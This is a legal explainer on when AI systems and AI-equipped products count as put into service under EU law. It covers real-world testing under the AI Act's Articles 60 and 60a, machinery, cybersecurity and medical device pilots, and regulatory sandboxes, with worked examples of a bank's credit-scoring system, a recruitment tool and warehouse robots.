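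The date the factory puts the cell into service also determines which law applies, because the Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. A product made for its maker's own use has never been on the market, so the factory has to show compliance at that point. If the cell began production on 15 January 2027, the directive would apply.

Machinery is now in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the factory should not have to carry out a separate assessment under that Act, as the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). New AI requirements in machinery law will apply by August 2028. On the Blue Guide's general approach, the existing cell would not have to meet them unless the factory substantially modifies it. An identical cell that starts work in September 2028 would have to meet them, because each machine has its own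 first use. The AI Act's protection for existing types would not exempt the new cell, because it concerns only duties under that Act.

### Case two: a bank writes its own credit-scoring system

A Dutch bank writes a system that scores people applying for consumer loans. Annex III lists evaluating individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except in systems used to detect financial fraud. A system that scored only companies would not fall under that entry.

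The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) mentions an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. This bank cannot use the exception because, under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and predicting from personal data whether someone will repay a loan is profiling. Leaving the final decision to a loan officer does not exempt the system either. Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, so it cannot take a system out of that category.

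The bank is both provider and deployer. It would still be the provider if it had hired a contractor to write the code, because the definition includes a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. An internal tool may carry no brand, but it would be odd if a company could escape the role by leaving its name off. If the bank buys a vendor's standard product under the vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider. A group with a separate IT subsidiary needs to decide which company takes the role, since a subsidiary that supplies the bank is not building for its own use.

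From January to June 2028 the bank trains and tests the system on old loan files. This is development under Article 2(8), although data protection law already applies. In July the system scores live applications, but no loan officer sees the results. The bank is not yet using the scores to make lending decisions, but because it is working with real applicants, it has to check the Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions. On 4 September loan officers in three branches start to see the scores and take them into account, so the bank puts the system into service that day. The national launch in November does not change that date.

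By 4 September the bank, as provider, needs technical documentation, instructions for its own loan officers, risk management, checks on its training data, automatic logs, a design that allows human oversight, and evidence of accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, though Article 17(4) lets banks meet most of that duty through the internal governance rules they already follow. It carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. It then draws up the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database, as the European Commission's question-and-answer page sets out.

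As deployer, the bank has the ordinary duties, such as oversight. It must also assess the system's effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first use and tell applicants that it is using the system.

If loan officers had begun using the scores in October 2027, before the high-risk rules apply, Article 111(2) would have exempted the bank from these duties until it significantly changed the system's design. Adding customers' spending records as a new input would probably count as a significant change, but routine recalibration on the same kinds of data probably would not. A bank that starts after the rules apply should describe its retraining plan in the first conformity assessment, because a change covered there is not a substantial modification and does not require a new assessment.

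### "We do not sell it" and "it is only a trial"

Companies that build for themselves often rely on the first of these arguments, which is correct only for laws that apply solely to supply to others. It fails under the AI Act and machinery law. Unless the purpose is medical or safety-related, a call centre that writes software to infer its agents' emotions from their voices breaks the Act's prohibition when it starts using the software, even if it never supplies it to anyone else.

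Putting a system into service can bring few duties. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A company that writes a tool to assign meeting rooms has put an AI system into service if the tool qualifies as one, but it has few duties beyond the general duty to support its staff's AI literacy. A company that builds a chatbot for its staff may also have to ensure that users are informed that the chatbot is an AI system.

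The argument that a system is still being tested usually fails because of what staff do during the trial. Suppose a personnel department builds a tool to rank employees for promotion and calls it a beta for eighteen months. If managers use the rankings from the first week, the tool is probably in service from that week. If the company insists that it is still testing, it is testing on real people in real-world conditions, and Article 2(8) does not exclude such testing from the AI Act.

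The research exemptions are narrow. Article 2(6) of the AI Act covers only systems that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development, so a promotion tool does not qualify merely because its data also interests the company's data scientists. The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so the exemption would not cover a pilot line in a production hall. The length of a trial does not determine whether a system has been put into service. A team that spends three years testing the promotion tool on invented employees is still developing it.

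## Testing an AI system on real people under the EU AI Act

A system that ranks job applicants well on last year's applications may rank them badly when new people apply for different jobs. The AI Act lets a provider find this out before launch by testing the system on real people, under rules similar to those for a small medical trial.

The Act covers tests in real-world conditions even while the system is unfinished, because the exclusion for development work in Article 2(8) does not extend to them. Under Article 3(57), however, such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions in Article 57, which governs regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, which governs tests outside them.

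A provider that wants to use a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox must either launch it and meet whatever duties then apply, or test it under Article 60. Calling the system a beta does not determine which route applies, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). The separate exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) makes no exception for real-world testing, but few commercial products qualify for the exclusion.

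### What counts as a real-world test

Under Article 3(57), the test must be temporary, use the system for its intended purpose, and take place outside a laboratory or simulated environment. It must also aim to gather reliable data and to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Many commercial pilots lack that aim. If a vendor lends a hiring tool to an employer only to find out whether the employer will pay for it, Article 3(57) does not cover the pilot. Neither Article 3(57) nor Article 60 forbids charging for a test, but a fee makes it harder to argue that the purpose was to collect evidence.

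It is less clear whether the definition covers a system that runs beside the existing process without influencing decisions. The Dutch bank in the previous section scored live loan applications for two months without showing the scores to its loan officers. The bank could argue that a credit score its loan officers never see is not serving its intended purpose. However, Article 60 allows law enforcement tests without consent only if they have no negative effect on the people involved, so the legislature evidently thought a harmless test could still be a real-world test. The safer course is to meet the conditions of Article 60 or to score only closed files.

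Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, so a company that tests an ordinary customer-service chatbot on the public outside a sandbox cannot rely on it and should treat the trial as a launch. The resulting obligations are usually light, mainly the transparency duty for chatbots.

### Article 60 step by step

The provider must meet all eleven conditions in the amended text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows beside the old version.

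Testing an AI system on real people starts with a *real-world testing plan*, which describes the test's objectives, methods, locations, participants, duration and monitoring. The provider submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in each member state where the test will run. The Commission has to specify the plan's contents in more detail through implementing acts.

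The authority must approve both the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the Act treats both as approved, unless national law does not recognise approval by silence. In that case the provider must wait for an actual authorisation. The Act does not specify whether a request for more information counts as an answer, so a provider that receives one should assume that it does and should not start testing merely because 30 days have passed.

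Some developers must also work out which authority to ask. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, possibly including a hiring tool. Article 60 still refers to the authority in the member state where the test takes place. The AI Office probably takes over that role, since the amendment gives it the powers of a market surveillance authority, but a developer in this position should write to both.

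Next, the provider registers the test in the EU database and receives a single identification number. Under Article 71(4), only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities can see the entry unless the provider agrees to publish it. Tests in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section, and providers register tests in critical infrastructure at national level. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a legal representative in the EU, and any transfer of test data to a non-EU country needs the safeguards required by EU law.

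The test may last only as long as its objectives require, and no more than six months. The provider can extend it once, by up to six months, if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The extension does not need a second approval, but the authority can still stop the test.

The Act requires appropriate protection for participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, but it does not specify what that protection involves. In a test of exam-marking software on fifteen-year-olds, reasonable protection would include asking parents for consent and keeping the teacher's mark as the official one.

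If another organisation takes part as the deployer, the provider must tell it everything relevant to its decision to join, give it instructions for use and sign an agreement with it that divides the responsibilities. The deployer's own duties may still apply during the test, because Article 3(57) suspends only duties that begin with placing on the market or putting into service, and Article 26 ties the deployer's duties to using the system. An employer testing a hiring system would therefore be wise to tell applicants about it and monitor it as if the full rules applied.

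Participants must give informed consent before they take part. Article 61 requires the provider to explain, concisely and clearly:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause;
- the conditions of the test, including how long each person's participation will last;
- the right to refuse, and to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any detriment;
- how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded;
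- the test's identification number and a contact at the provider.

The provider must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. The information given to participants includes the test's identification number, so the provider must register the test before issuing the consent forms. Consent to the test is separate from consent to the processing of personal data. The AI Act has its own definition of consent in Article 3(59), and recital 141 distinguishes the two kinds, although the online edition's pop-up note on Article 60 defines consent by reference to data protection law. A provider therefore needs a legal basis for processing the data as well as a signed form for the test.

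Police and other law enforcement bodies can test an AI system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

Qualified people at both the provider and the deployer must oversee the test and have the authority to intervene. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This last condition restricts test design the most. A credit limit is easy to restore, but an applicant rejected because of a low score cannot get the job once someone else has started work.

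During the test, authorities can make unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. The provider must report serious incidents under Article 73, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must reduce the risk immediately, or suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system and tell the authority about any suspension and the final results. Ethical review rules and ordinary liability law apply throughout.

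### When a condition fails

If a test fails to meet one of these conditions, Article 3(57) no longer protects it, but the test counts as a launch only if it also meets the definition of placing on the market or putting into service. Suppose a developer scores real job applicants without their consent and shows the results to nobody. The developer has breached Article 60, but it has not supplied the system to anyone, and nobody has used it to choose staff. If an employer had used the same system to draw up shortlists, the developer would almost certainly have put it into service.

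The penalties for launching and testing differ. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that launches a system without a conformity assessment breaches its main duties and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Article 60 is not among the provisions that carry this maximum, so member states set their own penalties for breaches of it. The amendment created an exception in new Article 75c, which lets the AI Office impose fines on that scale when a system it supervises breaches any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 60. A large AI developer that tests its own hiring tool carelessly may therefore face a higher fine than a small software firm that does the same.

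An authority can also suspend a test, end it or require changes without imposing a fine. Article 76 allows this when the authority learns of a serious incident or has other grounds for thinking that the test breaches Article 60 or 61.

### The 2026 changes: products in Sections A and B

Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. Since July 2026 it has also covered high-risk systems in products under Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

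The protection applies only under the AI Act. Article 60(1) leaves other laws on testing these products intact, and Article 3(57) refers only to placing on the market and putting into service "within the meaning of this Regulation". A company that lends 50 families a talking toy containing a high-risk AI system can run this as a test under Article 60, with the parents' consent and protection for the children. But the loan can also count as supply under toy safety law, in which case the company would have placed 50 toys on the market under that law. Medical devices also have their own rules on clinical trials.

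Section B products, such as cars, drones and now most robots, come under a new provision, *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Member states may allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products, but only after they adopt a testing framework, alone or jointly, and notify the Commission. Authorities must then help to remove practical obstacles, for instance by giving testers access to public infrastructure. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 18 November 2026 the Commission updated national representatives on testing frameworks for autonomous vehicles, but does not say whether these frameworks rely on Article 60a.

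Of the eleven conditions in Article 60(4), Article 60a keeps only points (d) to (j), which run from the EU representative to qualified oversight. It omits points (a), (b), (c) and (k). Instead of submitting a plan for approval, the provider must agree on one with the authority. The 30-day rule does not apply, so the authority's silence does not count as agreement.

No other requirement takes the place of registration. This creates a small contradiction, because point (i) still requires consent under Article 61, which requires the provider to give participants an identification number that comes from registration. A national framework can solve this by issuing its own numbers.

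The omission of point (k) is more serious, because that point requires that the system's outputs can be reversed and disregarded. A plausible reason for leaving it out is that an automated car's late braking cannot be undone, so a strict reversibility rule could have blocked most tests of moving machines. But the legislature could have kept the requirement that outputs can be disregarded, which would have guaranteed that a person can override the system. Frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection, and a careful member state would require an override on that basis.

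The other drafting problem is that the legislature did not amend Article 3(57), which still protects only tests that meet the conditions of Article 57 or 60. A test that complies with Article 60a may lack the registration and reversible outputs that Article 60 requires, so on a literal reading it gets no protection. The better reading is that the legislature forgot to amend Article 3(57). Article 60a carries over Article 60(2), which describes the testing as happening *before* a system is placed on the market or put into service. The amendment also adapted Article 76, on the supervision of tests, to cover Article 60a, which shows that the legislature meant the two kinds of test to work similarly.

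For now the mistake has little effect under the AI Act itself, because Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all of the Act's duties. Whether a test robot or car counts as placed on the market depends mainly on the product's own law. Article 60a(6) does not make clear how far that law applies during testing. Tests must comply with that law, but its requirements "shall not affect" Article 60a to the extent necessary to enable the testing. A manufacturer could read this as permission to test a prototype that does not yet meet the sector's rules. An authority could equally read it as a narrow rule against blocking tests altogether, so relying on the manufacturer's reading without the authority's written confirmation would be unwise.

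### Example: a recruitment tool and 400 applicants

A software company has built a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, an employment use listed in Annex III. It wants to test the tool with a retailer that is hiring 60 people in 2028, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply. Both companies are in the same member state, whose law treats an authority's silence as approval.

| Date in 2028 | Step |
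|---|---|
| 10 January | The company submits its testing plan to the authority |
| 10 February | The authority has not replied within 30 days, so the Act treats the plan and the test as approved |
| 14 February | The company registers the test and receives its identification number |
| 21 February | The company and the retailer sign an agreement on their responsibilities |
| 1 March | Applications open and the test begins |
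| 3 May | The company finds that the tool gives low scores to people returning from parental leave |
| 18 May | Last day to report this as a serious incident |
| 31 August | Last day of the test unless the company has notified an extension |
| 16 October | The company sells the tool for the first time, after a conformity assessment |

By the end of March, 520 people have applied. The application form asks for consent to the test on a separate page, and 400 agree. Applicants may worry that refusing will count against them, so the retailer has to design the process to prevent this. One recruiter reviews all 520 applications without seeing any scores. The tool then ranks the 400, and a second recruiter may add people to the shortlist because of a high score. The other 120 have no score that could help them, so the retailer gives their applications a second human review as well.

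The retailer also needs to keep the tool's outputs reversible, so it rejects no one because of a low score and keeps six of the 60 jobs open until the end of June. It can then still offer a job if an applicant asks it to disregard the score or the company finds an error. When three applicants withdraw from the test in April, the company deletes their data on request and the retailer continues to consider them in the ordinary way.

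The problem with parental leave is probably indirect sex discrimination. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so the company should report the problem even though nobody was physically hurt. The company suspends the test on 4 May, informs the authority, retrains the model and resumes on 1 June. It does not need a new plan, since the existing one already described how it would retrain the model. The Act has no rule that extends the testing period after a suspension, so the company still plans to finish by 31 August.

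From 1 September, the retailer must stop using the tool until the conformity assessment is complete. This is easy to overlook, especially if recruiters have grown used to the tool. If the retailer keeps using it with new applicants, the company has supplied a high-risk system without completing the required procedure, however careful the test was.

Suppose instead that an audit in July finds that the retailer never asked 15 of the 400 for consent. Read literally, Article 3(57) requires the test to meet *all* the conditions, so the company loses its protection and may have put the tool into service without a conformity assessment. The Act does not specify whether it loses protection for the whole test or only from the first mistake onward. An authority would more likely use Article 76 to order the company to correct the error, particularly if the company reports the missing forms itself. The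 company should still not rely on that leniency. At little expense, it can program the tool to refuse to process any applicant without a recorded consent.

### Testing before December 2027

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application in European Parliament Research's timeline. The amendment postponed the high-risk chapter but not Article 60, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog warns against assuming that the Act's whole chapter on sandboxes, which includes Article 60, has moved to 2027.

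The classification rules in Article 6 also start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, so a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and Article 60 has nothing to regulate. This argument is weak because amended Article 111(2) uses the term "high-risk" for systems that reached the market before the high-risk rules applied.

A provider gains fairly little from Article 60 before December 2027, because its main benefit is relief from the high-risk duties, which do not apply until then. The prohibitions apply during a test in any case. Testing avoids some transparency duties that come with a launch, but the provider must still explain the test to participants. The provider also gives up the grace period for existing systems.

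A company with a finished recruitment tool may therefore prefer to sell it in 2027. This is worse for the applicants, who in a test could refuse to take part, withdraw and have the score disregarded. After a sale, the AI Act gives them none of these rights, although data protection and equality law still protect them.

Article 60 is more useful when the system is unfinished or the trial will run past the deadline. A test that begins on 1 October 2027 and meets every condition can continue until the end of March 2028 without the high-risk duties applying. It also produces evidence for the conformity assessment, and the provider learns what the authority expects. However, the authority may not be ready. The European Union's amending regulation gives delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In a country that has not designated an authority,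 a provider has nobody to send the plan to and cannot treat silence as approval.

### The planned guidance on research exemptions

The Commission has promised guidance on exempt research. According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), stakeholders requested it, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. The Commission's fuller announcement, which the European Office of Cyprus reposted, covers both Article 2(6) and Article 2(8) and describes the work as a priority. It gives no date, however, and the eleven sets of guidance it lists for 2026 do not include a separate one on research. The Commission appears not to have published a draft by early December.

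A company that runs unfinished tumour-detection software on old, anonymised scans fairly clearly falls within the Article 2(8) exclusion. If it runs the software on scans of patients who are still waiting for a diagnosis, it should assume this is real-world testing, even if the radiologists see the results only after they have decided.

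## Piloting robots, connected products and medical devices in the EU

The AI Act's testing rules do not protect a company under other product laws. Robots, networked cameras and infusion pumps are each covered by their own product law as well, which determines whether customers or patients may try the product before it complies. Medical device law has a full procedure for trials. Cybersecurity law lets companies release unfinished software with a notice. Machinery law has no procedure for pilots, so a robot maker has to work out which kinds of trial take place before the law begins to apply.

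### Machines

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, but the event that triggers the rules hardly changes. The consolidated directive (European Union, 2019) already counted machinery supplied "for reward or free of charge" as placed on the market.

The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) gives the most detailed advice on trials, but it is not binding. The Commission is writing a new guide for the regulation. According to a compliance software company's page, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, four chapters were available by November 2026, none of them on trials, and the editors were still working on guidance for AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines. For now, the old guide is the best indication of how authorities will treat a pilot.

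A maker can rarely avoid the rules for complete machinery by calling a robot unfinished. A bare arm may be partly completed machinery, but the Commission treats a robot as complete if it has a gripper and a control system and can do a particular job by itself. A humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse fits that description. A robot that lacks only its guards or other protective parts is a non-compliant machine, which the maker may not supply. Under Article 3(1)(f) of the regulation, a machine that lacks only the software for its intended task is still a machine, so a maker cannot avoid the rules by shipping the hardware first and installing that software later.

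**Laboratory research.** Research machinery in temporary laboratory use is exempt and needs no assessment, marking or notice, but the Commission reads the exemption narrowly. The equipment must serve a particular research project and go out of use when the project ends. A general test rig that stays in the laboratory does not qualify, and neither does a robot in a customer's warehouse. Makers seldom need the exemption for prototypes in their own workshops, because testing there normally happens before a machine is supplied or put into service.

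**Demonstrations.** Article 4(2) of the EU Machinery Regulation contains a binding version of the Blue Guide's trade-fair exception. Member states may not prevent the display of a non-compliant machine at fairs, demonstrations or similar events if a visible sign makes clear that it does not comply and is not yet available. Demonstrations must also include adequate measures to protect people.

A display of this kind needs no approval, so it suits a maker that wants to show a prototype to buyers quickly. A one-day demonstration at a customer's site probably qualifies, although the regulation does not define the term. A trial lasting several weeks is hard to describe as an event, and a robot that spends the day moving the customer's stock is no longer on display. The maker should also avoid offering the prototype itself for immediate hire, because the Commission treats an offer that could lead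 to supply as placing on the market.

**Tests at the customer's premises.** The Commission accepts that machinery law does not yet apply when a maker needs to run a machine during construction, installation or adjustment. Its guide allows such tests at the user's site for "a short and limited period" under the maker's full control, including control over the people who take part. The maker must not get around the law by using a test for production.

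This passage is the closest thing to a rule on pilots, but it concerns installing and commissioning a machine that will normally stay where it is. Extending it to a prototype tested in a warehouse for three months is reasonable if the maker keeps possession of the robot and the test produces nothing the customer uses. The argument fails if the maker lends the robot to the customer, because the guide treats a free loan as placing on the market.

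A maker that keeps control of its robots can still fall under EU machinery law if the robots do real work. If the maker's engineers operate the robots and the customer pays for each box the robots move, the maker may not have transferred a machine to anyone. But it has used its own machines for their intended purpose, and the law also covers machines that makers put into service for their own use.

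National workplace safety rules, including those on work equipment, still protect the engineers and the warehouse staff during such a test.

The maker can complete the conformity assessment before the trial and send a CE-marked robot. This costs more at the start, but the customer can then use the robot for real work, pay for it and keep it. The maker can also make some changes during the pilot, because the regulation treats a change as a *substantial modification* only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A maker that plans weekly software updates should describe the limits of those updates in its risk assessment. If the main purpose of the pilot is to find out whether the robot helps the business, complying first is usually the only suitable route.

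A national testing framework under Article 60a of the AI Act may offer another route for robots with high-risk AI.

### Connected products and unfinished software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Duties to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

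Article 4 of the Act, as reproduced online by Prighter, allows two kinds of non-compliant release. One applies at fairs, demonstrations and similar events, where companies may present *or use* non-compliant products, including prototypes, with a visible sign. This is broader than the "display" that machinery law allows, but a connected robot has to satisfy both laws.

The other allowance covers unfinished software. A company may make it available on the market even though it does not comply, on these conditions:

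- the release lasts only for the limited period that testing requires;
- a visible sign makes clear that the software does not comply;
- the sign also makes clear that the software will not be available for purposes other than testing.

The Act limits the test period but does not set a number of days, so a company should write down what it wants to learn and when the test will end. A beta open for two years, with no test plan and a growing number of customers, would be difficult to defend. For software, the sign could be a notice on the download page and at login, though the Act does not prescribe a place.

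This allowance is more generous than the AI Act's testing rules because the company can open the test to the public and does not need signed consent or an authority's approval. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, the company should still assess the risks first, meet the security requirements as far as possible and not force users to upgrade to test versions. The allowance does not mention the reporting duties, so a company should assume that it must report an exploited vulnerability in a beta.

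Robot makers can use the allowance only for software, not for a prototype arm or sensor. Article 4(4) also excludes safety components under other EU product laws. A maker could test an unfinished dashboard for managing a fleet of robots under the notice, but not unfinished software that detects people and stops the machine, if machinery law treats that software as a safety component.

### Medical devices

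The Medical Device Regulation has its own trial process, the *clinical investigation*, which is a systematic study involving people to assess a device's safety or performance. The regulation excludes devices under investigation from its definitions of placing on the market and putting into service. A company can therefore supply an uncertified device to a hospital for a properly run investigation without triggering the duties that apply when a device is placed on the market or put into service.

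The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the study, applies to the national authority with a plan and the evidence gathered so far. An ethics committee reviews the study. For low-risk devices and non-invasive devices of medium risk, the sponsor may normally start once the authority has validated the application, unless the ethics committee has given a negative opinion or national law sets stricter rules. For invasive devices of medium risk and all high-risk devices, the sponsor must wait for authorisation. The authority has 45 days from validation to decide, or 65 if it consults experts.

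Participants must give informed consent, and the sponsor must have arrangements to compensate them for injury. The device must meet the ordinary safety and performance requirements except on the points under study, and its label must state that it is exclusively for clinical investigation. The sponsor must report serious adverse events during the study and submit a report on the study, normally within a year of its end. National rules govern more of the procedure for studies that do not aim to support certification.

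A clinical investigation is slow and expensive, but it produces clinical evidence that a company may need for certification anyway. A pilot cannot replace it. If a company lends a hospital uncertified software that reads scans, and doctors use the results to treat patients, the company has supplied a device unlawfully, even if everyone calls the loan an evaluation. A hospital that tries a certified device for its certified purpose before buying it normally needs no investigation, but it may need one if it tries the device on a new group of patients.

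Medical device software that reads scans may also be high-risk AI. Article 60 of the AI Act limits real-world tests of such AI to one year, including any extension, but clinical investigations can last longer. A recital of the 2026 amendment leaves other laws on real-world testing intact but does not address this conflict. If a study will still be running when the AI rules for medical devices begin to apply on 2 August 2028, its sponsor should raise the problem with both the medical device and AI authorities before enrolling patients.

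### Telling a pilot from service

For machines, the two most important questions are whether the customer has received the robot and whether the robot is doing its intended work. The answers to the other questions are mainly evidence about those two. Article numbers in the table refer to the Machinery Regulation.

| Question | What points to service | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the unit? | The customer holds it, or its staff operate it | Legal text on supply (Article 3(11)); Commission guidance on the maker's full control |
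| Does the customer rely on its work? | The robot handles real goods or orders | Legal text (Article 3(13)) |
| Does the customer pay? | A fee for each task or hour of work | Legal text makes payment irrelevant to supply; its value as evidence is inference |
| How long does it last? | It continues after the test plan is complete | Commission guidance, with no fixed limit |
| How many units are there? | More than the test needs | Inference; a single unit can meet the trigger |
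| Who may stop it? | The maker needs the customer's permission | Inference from the guidance on control |
| Do the results feed the design? | Nobody records faults or changes anything | Inference |

The last question is the easiest to misuse, because makers also collect data from finished products. A promise to learn from the pilot therefore does little to show that the robot is still under development. However, a pilot in which nobody records anything is very hard to defend as a test.

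The basis differs under the other two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a testing purpose and a limited period. Medical device law defines a study as one that assesses safety or performance, so the purpose of collecting results is part of the legal definition.

### Example: three humanoid robots in a warehouse

A maker sends three humanoid robots to a retailer's warehouse from 6 September to 28 November 2027 to carry crates from the shelves to the packing tables.

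For these 12 weeks, the maker's engineers run the robots in a closed aisle with crates of dummy goods. An engineer with a stop control stands beside each robot, and no warehouse employee gives the robots instructions. Under the contract, the maker keeps possession and the retailer only provides space. Under the approach in the Commission's guide, the maker has probably neither placed the robots on the market nor put them into service.

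The pilot's weak point is its length, since 12 weeks is long for a "short and limited" test. The maker's case is stronger if its plan accounts for the time, for example two weeks to map the aisle, four to practise handling crates, three to test stops near people and three to test faults. Before the first run, the maker and the retailer should assess the risks to staff working nearby.

The test would end early if a manager let the robots carry real orders on one busy afternoon in October. That would be their first use for their intended purpose, and the definition has no minimum duration.

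On 15 November the retailer asks to keep the robots until 16 January to help with the Christmas rush. They would carry customers' orders from 29 November, so the maker would meet the trigger by then at the latest. It could meet the trigger on the day it agrees to the request, because the Commission's Blue Guide treats an agreement to hand over an existing product as a supply. Calling the new period an extension of the pilot would not change this.

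The maker needs a complete conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity, CE marking and instructions for each of the three robots before it agrees. Two weeks is very little time for that, especially if a notified body has to assess the system that detects people. The maker should have prepared before September by:

- asking the retailer whether it might want to keep the robots, and starting the assessment in the spring if so;
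- writing into the contract that the robots leave on 28 November unless they comply by then;
- forbidding real orders during the test;
- recording how each test robot differs from the version under assessment, or planning to replace the three with production units.

If the maker has done none of this, it should take the robots back on 28 November, even though the retailer will lose them at its busiest time.

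Ten more robots arrive on 13 December and start work the same day. No one can argue that they are being tested. Each robot is placed on the market separately and needs its own CE marking and declaration.

The ten new robots also arrive two days after the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin to apply. They must comply in full, and the maker must provide security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. The first three robots were already lawfully on the market, so they are exempt from most of these duties unless the maker substantially modifies them later. The maker will probably bring all 13 up to the same standard, because running two versions of the software in one warehouse would be awkward.

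If the maker skipped the assessment in November, adding ten robots increases the number it may have to correct or withdraw. Under the Commission's machinery guide, corrective measures should cover every unit with the same design defect across the EU market. An authority that finds a design defect in the safety stop of one of the first three robots could therefore require the maker to correct or withdraw all 13 during the Christmas rush.

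## Using a regulatory sandbox in the EU and the United States

A company that is unsure whether its pilot is lawful can sometimes ask a regulator to supervise the pilot in a regulatory sandbox. Under the EU AI Act, the company gets advice, a report it can use later, and protection from some fines while it keeps to an agreed plan. In the American state schemes, the state agrees to suspend or relax enforcement of certain rules for a time.

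EU and US companies need help with different problems. An EU provider of a high-risk system has many duties and may not know how to meet them. A US developer usually has no general AI duties to meet before release, but its software may break an older law, such as a rule that only a licensed doctor may renew a prescription.

### How an EU sandbox works

A provider applies to the authority that runs the sandbox, and the authority has three months to decide under Article 58 of the AI Act. It considers whether the project raises a real legal or practical difficulty, what regulators and the sector would learn from it, its public benefit, its maturity and its novelty. Using existing technology in a new field can count as novel. The authority can reject applicants, who can then appeal.

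The provider and the authority then agree a *sandbox plan*, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. Article 57 allows the plan to include supervised tests in real-world conditions. Since the 2026 amendment, the provider no longer needs a separate testing plan for these tests, because the sandbox plan includes it.

A supervised test in a sandbox, like one under Article 60, does not count as a launch if it meets the conditions. Article 60's conditions, such as signed consent and the six-month limit, do not automatically apply inside a sandbox. Instead, Article 58 requires the authority to agree on specific safeguards with the participant. Most authorities will probably still ask for consent, or for a very good reason for omitting it.

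The Act sets no maximum length for a sandbox project. The authority fixes a period that suits the project's complexity and scale, and can extend it. At the end, the authority must write an exit report on the activities and results and, if the provider asks, supply written proof of the activities completed successfully. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take these documents "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree.

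Most robot makers cannot use an AI Act sandbox for their robots' safety functions until machinery law incorporates the Act's high-risk requirements, which must happen by August 2028. They could apply for a sandbox earlier with software that scores warehouse staff, because that is an Annex III use.

### Fines and liability

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not impose administrative fines for breaches of the AI Act if the participant observes the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A company that extends its test to a second city without amending the plan loses this protection, even if it runs the second test just as carefully.

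The protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance. If a company tests a medical chatbot with only the AI authority involved, the data protection authority can still fine it. The company should therefore ask when it applies which authorities will take part, and have the plan name them.

The sentence on fines also refers only to "prospective providers", while the sentence before it, on liability, refers to "providers and prospective providers". On a literal reading, a company that already has a version of its system on the market might get no protection from fines when it brings a new version into the sandbox. This is probably loose drafting, since the rule's purpose applies equally to both, but such a company could ask the authority to state its view in writing.

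The authority keeps its other powers. It can suspend the test, or end the company's participation if the company cannot reduce a serious risk. The company remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. The agreed plan does not stop someone from suing if a sandboxed system wrongly denies them a benefit.

### Reusing personal data

Article 59 allows a company in a sandbox, but not one testing outside it, to use personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, solely to develop, train and test certain systems in the public interest. The permitted fields are public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, and public administration and services. A tool to detect lung disease might qualify, but a tool to predict which shoppers will cancel a subscription would not.

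The participant may use personal data only if it needs the data to meet the high-risk requirements and anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough. It must process the data in a separate, protected environment, keep logs, and delete the data when the project ends or the retention period expires. It must also publish a short summary of the project.

Processing under Article 59 may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used. The article therefore helps with training on old records, but it cannot be the legal basis for a live test in which the system influences what happens to those people. A project that does both needs a separate legal basis under data protection law for the live test.

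### Does an EU sandbox suspend any rule?

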